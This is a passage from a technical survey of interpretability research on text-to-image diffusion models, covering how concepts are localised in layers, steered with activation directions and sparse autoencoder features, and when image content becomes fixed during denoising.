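The same reasoning applies to whole layers. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and observes what changes. The component swaps with which Yamamoto and colleagues changed the colour of a door are one example. Causal tracing is a version of activation patching that researchers first used to find where language models store facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion in three runs with the same prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh":

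1. In the clean run, the model generates the image normally, and the researcher saves the activations of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, the input is still corrupted, but the researcher replaces one layer's activations with the saved ones at every denoising step.

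If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to restore it. To measure recovery, Basu and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matches the original caption. If the score is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.18 in the corrupted run and 0.27 in the restored run, the layer has recovered 0.09 of the lost 0.12. People judged a small set of restored images to set the minimum score that counted as a recovery. The researchers repeated the procedure for each layer, using 168 captions about objects, 560 about style, 560 about colour, and others about actions.

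In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the image, and only at the last word of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). This held for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore the image, but which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, actions or colours, while a cross-attention layer in the bottleneck restored only actions. Most of the other cross-attention layers had little effect, which surprised Basu and colleagues because text enters the U-Net there.

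A layer that restores the concept doesn't necessarily store it. Basu and colleagues also corrupted the entire text embedding and found that some U-Net layers could still bring the picture close to the original. The saved activations come from the run that generated the original, so they may contain much of that picture. Copying them at every step could therefore restore a Van Gogh painting even if the layer doesn't store his style.

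Causal tracing also tests only whether a layer is sufficient to produce a concept. If two layers each carry enough information to produce Van Gogh's style, restoring either one brings the style back, so tracing identifies both, even though the model could still produce the style with either one removed. A long list of layers may therefore include many that the model doesn't need.

### Giving some layers a different prompt

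Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated causal tracing on newer models and found that the earlier result for the text encoder didn't hold for all of them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single critical place as version 1.5. SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses a different type of encoder, T5, had none. In the U-Net, about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore the image, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

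They then introduced a second test, LocoGen, which removes information from a few layers. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a small group of neighbouring layers receives "a house in the style of a painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, the model needs the artist's name in those layers. LocoGen tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and selects the one with the largest effect. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 groups of three. The search starts with small groups and increases the size until one works.

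The table shows where the selected group begins. "Facts" are things such as who the British monarch is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | layer 8 | layer 6 | layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | layer 8 | layer 8 | layer 7 |
| SDXL | layer 45 | layer 15 | layer 45 |

The groups of layers are small. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 they contain two of the 16 cross-attention layers. In SDXL, three layers control style and five control objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the change, and confirmed the expected effect in 92.58% of their judgements. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. The group began at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president.

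OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, had the same critical layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that the architecture matters more than the training data. But OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's weights, so it may have inherited the layers' roles. A better test would compare two models with the same architecture that were trained separately. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 come close to this, and their critical layers differ for objects and facts. Basu and colleagues suggest that the models' different text encoders could explain the difference.

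In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues narrowed the search from whole layers to individual neurons. They ranked the 1,280 neurons in the critical layers by how differently each responded to prompts with and without a given artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed the artist's style, although image quality fell as they switched off more.

LocoGen and causal tracing measure different things, so their results are compatible even though LocoGen finds knowledge concentrated in a few layers of the U-Net and causal tracing finds it spread across many. LocoGen identifies where the U-Net needs to receive the words "Van Gogh". The layers that turn this information into swirling brushstrokes may come later, and causal tracing can detect those as well.

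### Localisation in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the prompt-swapping test to three newer models: PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, FLUX, with 57, and SANA, with 10. Trying every group of blocks would be slow, so they first ranked the blocks with a measure that includes the values as well as the attention weights:

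contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aₕ(i, j) vₕ(j) Wₕ ‖

Here aₕ(i, j) is the weight that image patch i gives to word j in head h, vₕ(j) is the word's value vector, and Wₕ is the matrix that converts the head's output before the network adds it to the patch. The length of the sum measures how far the word moves the patch's vector. Averaging over all patches, prompts and seeds gives each block one score per concept.

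To check the ranking, Zarei and colleagues replaced the concept with a general term, such as "the Batman" with "a character", in only the top-ranked blocks. PixArt-α has cross-attention, so they only had to change the text embedding that those blocks receive. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so they ran both the original and general prompts and copied the general prompt's text vectors into the selected blocks of the original run.

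In PixArt-α, changing four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists tested. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find a pattern in the lists of artists, and it suggested that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Example images fit this idea, but GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence because it was based on lists of names.

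The pattern also varied with the model and the subject. SANA concentrated most concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, changing just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were much harder to remove. A model may need the name "Batman" to draw the character, while other words in the prompt or the partly generated image could be enough to suggest an animal.

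The ranking worked nearly as well as an exhaustive search. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues tested all 28 groups of six consecutive blocks, including groups that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best group lowered a style similarity score by 0.0812. The six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0700, 86% as much, in about a twenty-eighth of the time. They didn't report the average effect across groups, so it is unclear how much worse an arbitrary choice would be.

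All of these tests corrupt or replace a word in the prompt, but the model also has to fill in details that the prompt leaves open. A prompt for "a doctor", for example, doesn't specify the doctor's age, clothes or surroundings. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* argues that the layers responsible for such details may differ from those that respond to explicit instructions. It therefore looks for the layers that fill in unstated details with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations.

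### Does localisation show where to edit?

Intuitively, the best place to change a concept is where the model stores it. The most direct test of this assumption used a language model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then rewrote each fact by editing various layers, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers where tracing had located it.

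The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This is likely because an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Every tested layer except the last gave an average success score above 96%, even though tracing placed the facts in many different layers.

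Hase and colleagues also tried an edit designed to resemble causal tracing. It trained the model to give the correct answer even when the input was corrupted. Tracing predicted this edit's success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Localisation may therefore be more useful for some kinds of edit than for others.

The evidence from image models is more favourable, but it comes from less demanding tests. In 2023, Basu and colleagues edited each self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Only edits to the first layer, which causal tracing had identified, removed styles and objects or updated facts. This is a clear success for localisation, but because the location was the same for every concept, it doesn't show whether tracing could predict the best layer for Van Gogh as opposed to Monet. That kind of prediction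 failed in GPT-J. When Prakash and colleagues added spectacles to two characters, the edits worked best in different halves of SDXL-Turbo's U-Net, which suggests that such differences matter in image models too.

Finding the right layers isn't always enough. In 2024, Basu and colleagues located DeepFloyd's critical layers for individual prompts, but editing the weights in those layers failed. Their method changes how the model processes the last word of the subject. In a CLIP encoder, the last word of a name collects the information from the whole name. In a T5 encoder, which DeepFloyd uses, positions also draw on later words, so information about the subject also ends up in other positions. The edit may have been in the right layers but missed some of the relevant words.

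Zarei and colleagues used their rankings to choose which blocks of PixArt-α to retrain. To teach the model a particular dog from a few photos, they retrained nine of the 28 blocks. The results followed new prompts better than when they retrained the whole model, and other breeds of dog changed less. To remove an artist's style, they retrained five blocks. This worked about as well as retraining all 28, did less damage to other styles, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. But other concepts may have changed less just because they changed fewer of the model's weights. They compared their method only with retraining the whole model, not with retraining five or nine randomly chosen blocks, which would have separated this effect from the benefit of choosing the right ones.

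## Steering with directions and sparse features

Once researchers know which layers respond to a concept, they can steer the model by changing the activations in those layers while it runs. The prompt and weights can stay the same, and the change can be set to any strength, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not.

### Concepts as directions

A region's activation vector at a given layer is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If making a portrait look like anime moves its points in much the same direction as making a castle look like anime, a researcher can find that direction from a few examples and apply it to other pictures.

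The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract averages:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + α v

Here h is the activation vector and α is the steering strength. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 5) for prompts with "anime style" and (1, 4) for the same prompts without it. The direction is then (2, 1). If the vector for a castle picture is (0, 6), steering moves it to (1, 6.5) at a strength of 0.5 and to (−2, 5) at a strength of −1. Averaging over many prompts removes accidental differences, such as a changed pose, but not those that regularly accompany the concept. If the anime pictures also tend to show younger people, the direction includes youth.

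Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh showed in 2022 that the U-Net's bottleneck has directions of this kind. They worked with diffusion models that generate faces and other images without a prompt, and used CLIP to train a small network to find shifts in the bottleneck. A shift that added a smile to one face also added one to others. Later researchers learned bottleneck vectors for Stable Diffusion, but diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

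### Steering cross-attention

In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) applied the subtraction to the outputs of the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". For each layer and denoising step, they averaged the outputs over all image regions and pairs, separately for the two kinds of prompt. They then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a steering vector s. They used 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

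A fixed strength works badly for removing a concept. "A furious man" contains more anger than "an angry man", and the background of either picture contains hardly any. CASteer therefore measures how far each region's vector already points along s, using the dot product ⟨s, h⟩, and subtracts in proportion:

h′ = h − β max(⟨s, h⟩, 0) s

Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Their dot product is 2. With β = 1, the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along s. With β = 2, the value used in the main experiments, it is (−0.4, −2.2), so the component along s changes from 2 to −2 while the vector keeps its length. A region whose dot product with s is zero or negative stays the same.

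The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 7 after steering against nudity. To steer against a broader range of content, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for seven categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 25.6%, compared with 27.0% for the best competing method. A single direction seems to work much better for nudity than for such a mixed group.

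Steering also affected concepts it was not meant to change. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it 25% of the time, down from 95%, but its accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 86%.

A direction found in one model sometimes works in a closely related one. Vectors from a single step of SDXL-Turbo could steer SDXL at every step. Prakash and colleagues trained a small network to translate activations from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original, and used it to transfer a direction, but they showed the result for only two prompts. *EquiSteer* (2026) uses CASteer's vectors to reduce bias instead of removing concepts.

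### Directions shared by text and images

Lin and colleagues found no mechanistic studies of unified models for their 2025 survey. In October 2026, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues published one, *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They tested whether a direction found in text could steer images, and whether one found in images could steer text. Their three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, are autoregressive and use the same weights for text and images.

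For each of eight concepts, Zeng and colleagues made 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited in opposite directions. For each kind of pair, they subtracted the average activations for one side from those for the other, then added the resulting vectors to a few neighbouring layers while the model generated text or images. An AI judge had to choose whether the steered or unsteered output showed more of the concept.

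They averaged the judge's success rate over a range of strengths, then divided the transferred vector's average by that of the vector from the same medium. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. Emotion transferred best, while left and right hardly transferred. A vector for formal language also made the clothes and rooms in pictures more formal.

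In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because the image vectors' average success rates were only 0.44 and 0.43, below the 0.5 that a judge would score by guessing every time. Zeng and colleagues also set a separate range of strengths for each model and setting, extending just past the point where the output broke down, so the percentages do not compare vectors at equal strength. The UniAR result is still useful in practice because pairs of sentences are much easier to produce than pairs of images that differ in only one respect.

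### Concept Sliders

Concept Sliders, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, store a direction in a LoRA adapter instead of a vector of activations. To build an age slider, they train the adapter so that the model's noise prediction for "person" moves towards this target:

target = ε̂(person) + η [ε̂(old person) − ε̂(young person)]

All three predictions on the right come from the original model, and η sets how far the target moves. If the predictions for one number are 0.5 for "person", 0.7 for "old person" and 0.4 for "young person", the target at η = 1 is 0.8. To keep an age slider from changing other attributes, training can use pairs of prompts that hold those attributes constant, such as an old and a young person of the same ethnicity. Sliders can also learn from pairs of images when a change is hard to describe.

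The adapter changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + α B A

The matrix B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For a layer with 1,280 × 1,280 weights, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 weights, about 0.6% as many as the layer itself. The user sets α when generating an image. Setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while positive values make people older and negative values make them younger. Users can load several sliders at once.

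A plain steering vector adds the same shift everywhere. An adapter multiplies the incoming activations, so its effect depends on what is already in the image. CASteer's removal rule also depends on the image, and the two methods turn out to be closely related. If one vector per layer serves every denoising step, and the rule that spares negative dot products is dropped, CASteer can be built into the weights of the layer that produces the cross-attention output:

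W′ = (I − β s sᵀ) W = W − β s (sᵀ W)

The last term is a column multiplied by a row, which is a LoRA adapter of rank 1. CASteer calculates its adapter from averages, while Concept Sliders are trained. Sliders are still used as a baseline, for example for Yamamoto and colleagues' activation reader.

### Sparse autoencoders

Steering vectors and sliders require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the activations, and people then work out what each one means. Individual neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

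Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

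Suppose the activation is (3.1, 4) and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder has three features: "fur" with the direction (1, 0), "red" with (0, 1) and "red fur" with (0.6, 0.8). It could represent the activation in two ways:

| Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur 3.1, red 4 | (3.1, 4) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| red fur 5 | (3, 4) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

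The less accurate description has the lower loss because it is sparser. Training also adjusts the directions, so the autoencoder learns features that allow short descriptions of common activations.

The example also shows a weakness. The fox is red, but the "red" feature is at zero because "red fur" already represents the color, so switching off "red" would still leave the fox red. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this problem, called feature absorption, in language models. The same autoencoder can also learn different features when training starts from different random weights. A list of sparse features is therefore one possible way to divide up a model's concepts, and another training run might merge or split them differently.

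Many recent autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature values and sets the others to zero. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on SDXL Turbo. They collected 384 million vectors from each of four parts of the U-Net, using 1.5 million prompts. Their best autoencoders have 5,120 features, of which up to 160 are active in any one region. The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but their features also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model.

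### Training on diffusion transformers

The same recipe initially failed on FLUX.1 [schnell]. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became useful, which left fewer than 1,000. The autoencoders still accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations. Most of that variation lies along a few dozen directions, so an autoencoder can score well by capturing only those. Rescaling the activations so that each direction varied by the same amount cut the share of dead features to under 30%.

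Because activations also change with the noise level t, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, gave the autoencoder that level and let it rescale and shift its input accordingly:

x′ = x (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

They trained autoencoders on all 28 blocks of PixArt-α, with and without this change. They also tried training on a random sixteenth of the image regions at a time. The table shows averages on 500 new image-prompt pairs. A cosine similarity of 1 means the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original.

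| Autoencoder | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary, random regions | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, random regions | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Giving the autoencoder the noise level reduced the squared error by 17–19%. Most of the improvement in cosine similarity, however, came from the random sampling, which an ordinary autoencoder can also use. Huang and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into PixArt-α and found that its noise predictions were about as accurate as before. The features ranged from general ones, such as "far" and "shadow", to details such as an eagle's beak.

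*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) also follows sparse features from step to step. *TA-SAE* argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders are not designed to account for how generation progresses, and that this causes failures that the standard measures miss.

### Finding out what a feature means

A newly trained feature is identified only by a number. Researchers usually name it by looking at the images, or parts of images, where it is most active. Shabalin and colleagues automated this for FLUX.1 [schnell]. They gave a vision-language model images with the active areas painted blue, and it described what they had in common. The model then classified other images by whether they fitted the description. A description scored well if it picked out the images where the feature was active. Sparse features scored better than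 neurons, though a few neurons did extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues caution that the procedure may favour simple properties such as colour.

Example images can also mislead, because everything in them may look relevant. In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tried the opposite approach of creating an image that activates a feature as strongly as possible:

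z\* = argmax over z of fᵢ(αₜ z + σₜ ε) − R(z)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and z is a clean latent. In some runs, as in the formula, the method adds fresh noise at the chosen noise level before each pass through the network. R penalises latents that the decoder can't turn into a normal picture. The method changes z in 100 small steps and then decodes it.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 styles. Maximising feature 9984 produced colourful strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training images that activated this feature most were all composed along the same diagonal but had no object or texture in common, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from those images alone. Another feature produced human figures. When they maximised a single channel of the layer instead of a sparse feature, they mostly got muddled images,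 such as a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

Some of this clarity may come from the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski first steered the model with the feature, then started the optimisation from the resulting picture. Without that starting picture, every test ended in noise. The optimised images also activated feature 9984 two to three times as strongly as anything in normal use, so they may exaggerate what the feature does. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and kept the better of two noise settings for each feature.

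Steering with feature 9984 produced uniform grey-beige strokes. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and still be of little use for controlling a picture.

### Turning features on and off

Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it, as they do with a steering vector. They can also limit the change to part of the image. Surkov and colleagues built a tool that lets the user paint the area where a feature should take effect.

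This method adds the feature to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't damage the image. But whatever the autoencoder failed to capture also stays in the activation, and if part of a concept lies there, no combination of features can remove it.

With guidance, a feature added to the predictions both with and without the prompt largely cancels out. For SDXL, Surkov and colleagues therefore added the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracted it in the run without.

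They tested this kind of control on 296 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of edit. One pair asked for "a cute little pig with big eyes" and for the same picture with a bunny instead. They generated both images from the same noise, used a segmentation model to find the animals, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in one animal than in the other. They then moved the top features from one run into the other. CLIP measured how well the result matched the new prompt, and another network measured how much the picture had changed overall.

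For the same amount of change, edits with sparse features matched the new prompt better than edits with neurons or plain steering in every category except object deletion, where deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Plain steering, which transferred the whole activation, was also highly effective. The main advantage of sparse features was allowing smaller, more selective changes. As more features were transferred, the results came close to those of plain steering.

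The location of the useful features depended on the edit. Those for colour, material, background and style were mostly in block up.0.1, in the upsampling half of the U-Net. Basu and colleagues found that the style layers in SDXL begin at layer 45, which is in the same block if they numbered the layers in the order the model runs them. Features from the bottleneck had little effect, which contrasts with Kwon's early results, though those came from very different models.

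On FLUX.1 [schnell], Shabalin and colleagues found that steering worked only when the prompt suited the feature. Adding an anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suggest that steering a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have prepared a suitable image. Steering at all seven steps left visible flaws, so they steered only the first five. Subtracting features removed only small details.

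### Does a meaningful feature also control the image?

These demonstrations used features picked by hand or found by first generating the desired image. D-Scope, published in September 2026, tests whether a short description is enough to find a feature that makes the requested change, and measures how much the rest of the image changes.

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, autoencoder type and data preparation. Accurate reconstruction was again a poor predictor of useful features. One autoencoder captured 99.97% of the variation in an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt but used only 1.5% of its features.

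For each feature, D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space, turns them into one average vector. Given a request such as "red dress", the system picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for that text. This often selects a feature for dresses rather than for red. A second version therefore subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and picks the feature whose average is closest to the difference.

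D-Scope then adds the selected feature at every denoising step, but only inside a mask around the object:

h′ = h + M ρ R û

M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, û is the feature's direction, R is the typical length of an activation vector at that step, and ρ is the strength. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one or opening a closed umbrella. SigLIP 2 measures how much better the object matches the request after the edit. A separate network measures how much the picture changed outside the mask.

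For comparison, Xu and colleagues also generated each image from a rewritten prompt with the same starting noise. They calculated an ordinary steering vector from the difference between this image and the original. The table gives the gain in matching the request, followed by the change outside the mask, both multiplied by 1,000. The feature results come from one of the best types of autoencoder and use the version that subtracts the object's name.

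| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |
| Steering vector made from the target image | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
| One sparse feature | 33.4 / 166 | 21.7 / 52 | 30.0 / 242 |

A single feature found from a few words had 75–86% of the effect of a steering vector that required the target image. Averaged over all 15 autoencoders tested for each model, the figures were 69–82%. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes and states.

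The rewritten prompt changed the rest of the picture much more than steering did, but it had no mask. Even with a mask, steering altered the surroundings because attention carries information from the steered regions to the others. Sparse features didn't reliably reduce this spillover. The feature changed the surroundings slightly more than the ordinary steering vector did in SANA-Sprint and SANA, and slightly less in Nitro-1-PixArt. Subtracting the object's name improved the match for every autoencoder, but in SANA it also increased the change outside the mask every time.

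All of these gains are optimistic because Xu and colleagues tried ten values of the strength ρ in every case and reported the image with the highest SigLIP 2 score. They had also used SigLIP 2 to help select the feature, so some images may score well without looking right to a person. The ordinary steering vector also had ten attempts, but the rewritten prompt had only one, so the features' comparison with the vector is fairer than their comparison with the prompt. Choosing the strength for the best match can also harm the rest of the picture. In one red-dress example, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the mask without improving the match.

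In a separate test, Xu and colleagues tried to remove ten artistic styles by reversing one feature for each. As a control, which the main benchmark lacks, they also tried using the feature for a different style. A classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt's with the right feature, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% with the wrong one. The effect was therefore specific to the chosen feature, although they had used these same results to pick the best autoencoder for each model. The effect also varied by style. In SANA-Sprint, the method largely removed the mosaic style but had little effect on neon lines, and the reverse was true in Nitro-1-PixArt.

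## When the content of an image is decided

A steering direction that works at one denoising step can fail at another. Moving a dog to the other side of a picture probably requires a change before the dog's position is fixed, while a change to its collar can come later. Several research groups have tried to find out when each part of a picture becomes fixed.

If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the prompt, settings and seed determine the whole image before the first step, but it may not be possible to read the result from them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, studied a small model that generates faces without a prompt. They trained a classifier to predict from the starting noise alone whether the finished face would smile. It was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the noise fully determined the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly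 over the sampling steps as the face became clearer.

Content can also be detectable while it is still changeable. If a probe finds the dog on the left at step 3, an intervention at step 4 may still move it to the right. When content counts as "decided" therefore depends on the method used to detect or change it.

### Switching the prompt partway

The simplest intervention is to change the prompt during generation. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, start with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they replace it with "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the model finish. A vision-language model then answers whether the person in the image is old. Concept insertion success is the share of seeds for which the answer is yes:

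CIS(s) = (images that show the concept after a switch at step s) / (all images with a switch at step s)

Repeating this for every step gives a curve. Suppose a model takes 50 steps and the researcher uses 100 seeds:

| Switch after step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images showing an old person | 98 | 92 | 70 | 50 | 22 | 3 |

In this invented example, the latest switch that still works 70% of the time comes after step 20 (40% of the run), and the latest that works 50% of the time comes after step 25 (50% of the run). Sammani and colleagues summarise each curve by these two points. The distance between them, here 10% of the run, measures how much the exact timing matters.

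The base prompt must not produce the concept by itself, so Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that already produced an old person. Where too few seeds remained, they also used the concept as a negative prompt. This may bias the result, because it pushes the early picture away from the concept and could make a later insertion harder.

The experiment used about 800 descriptions, made by placing each concept in eight contexts, and covered Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1 [dev]. The order was similar in all five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early, and their chance of appearing fell sharply as the switch came later. Age and gender could usually be added as late as the middle of the run, and accessories could be added latest of all. In SDXL, an accessory had a 50% chance of appearing after a switch at 59% of the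 run. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, that point came at 47% for accessories and 31% for physical traits.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], the two flow-matching models, generally had steeper curves and often needed earlier switches. PixArt-α is also a transformer but belongs with the slower group, so the transformer design alone doesn't explain the difference. The models also differ in size, training data and noise schedule, so these comparisons can't show that flow matching is the cause.

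How late something could be added to an image also depended on context. In SDXL, a cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could, and medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street. A baby could be added later in a playground than at a bus stop, while the reverse was true of a teenager. This is probably because an unusual combination requires a larger change to the unfinished image. Average times per category can therefore mislead a user who wants an unusual combination.

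Removing a concept by switching back to the base prompt tended to stop working earlier in generation than adding one. Removal is weaker evidence about timing, because the concept has shaped the image from the first step. When Sammani and colleagues added two concepts at once in Stable Diffusion 2.1, most pairs behaved much as each concept did alone. An exception was "female" and "sketch", which could both be added later together than separately.

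The curves are fairly robust to changes in the measurement. Five wordings of the same base prompt gave similar curves in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and so did four vision-language models on six kinds of animal. The second check compares the vision-language models' judgments with each other, not with people's.

A failed prompt switch shows only that the new prompt can no longer change the picture, not that the picture is settled. Mazur and colleagues found that text has less influence in the later steps of FLUX.1 [schnell]. A stronger intervention inside the network might still change the picture.

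### Using the curves for editing

The same procedure can edit an image the model has generated. The user repeats the run with the same seed and switches the prompt partway through. Switching later preserves more of the original but makes the new concept less likely to appear. Sammani and colleagues compared this with Stable Flow, an editing method for newer models, and with a version of Prompt-to-Prompt that can edit existing images. They used 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each.

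All three measures in the table use CLIP, and higher is better. The last one checks whether the image changed in the same direction as the prompt.

| Method | Similarity to original | Match with new prompt | Change in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt version | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch with 30% expected success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
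| Switch with 50% expected success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch with 70% expected success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch with 90% expected success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

Only the switch with 50% expected success beat both competitors on all three measures. Sammani and colleagues recommend the range from 50% to 70%, because earlier switches visibly alter the rest of the picture. In that range, the concept will be missing from 30–50% of the results, so users may need to try several seeds.

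The method needs no training or access to activations, only a sampler that allows the prompt to change during the run. Measuring the curve takes a lot of computation, because a single curve with 100 seeds and 50 possible switching steps requires 5,000 finished images, although Sammani and colleagues note that fewer switching points would be enough.

### Early signs of layout

Researchers had already found that the network represents the layout of a picture before that layout is visible. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One kind predicted which regions would belong to the main object, and another predicted each region's distance from the viewer. The labels came from other models that analysed the finished pictures.

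The score for the main object is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the predicted and actual areas. If both areas cover 100 squares and share 80, the score is 0.8. At step 5 of 15 the probes averaged 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 at the last step. The decoded picture at step 5 still looked like noise, and a probe on the image decoder scored only 0.15. Probes on a network with random weights reached at most 0.30, so the result depended on what Stable Diffusion had learned.

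To test whether the model uses this information, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg changed the activations in the first five steps until the probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away in each direction. The prompt and seed stayed the same. In the new pictures, the main object's median Dice score against the requested position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. The layout was readable by step 5, and changes made only in later steps couldn't effectively move the object.

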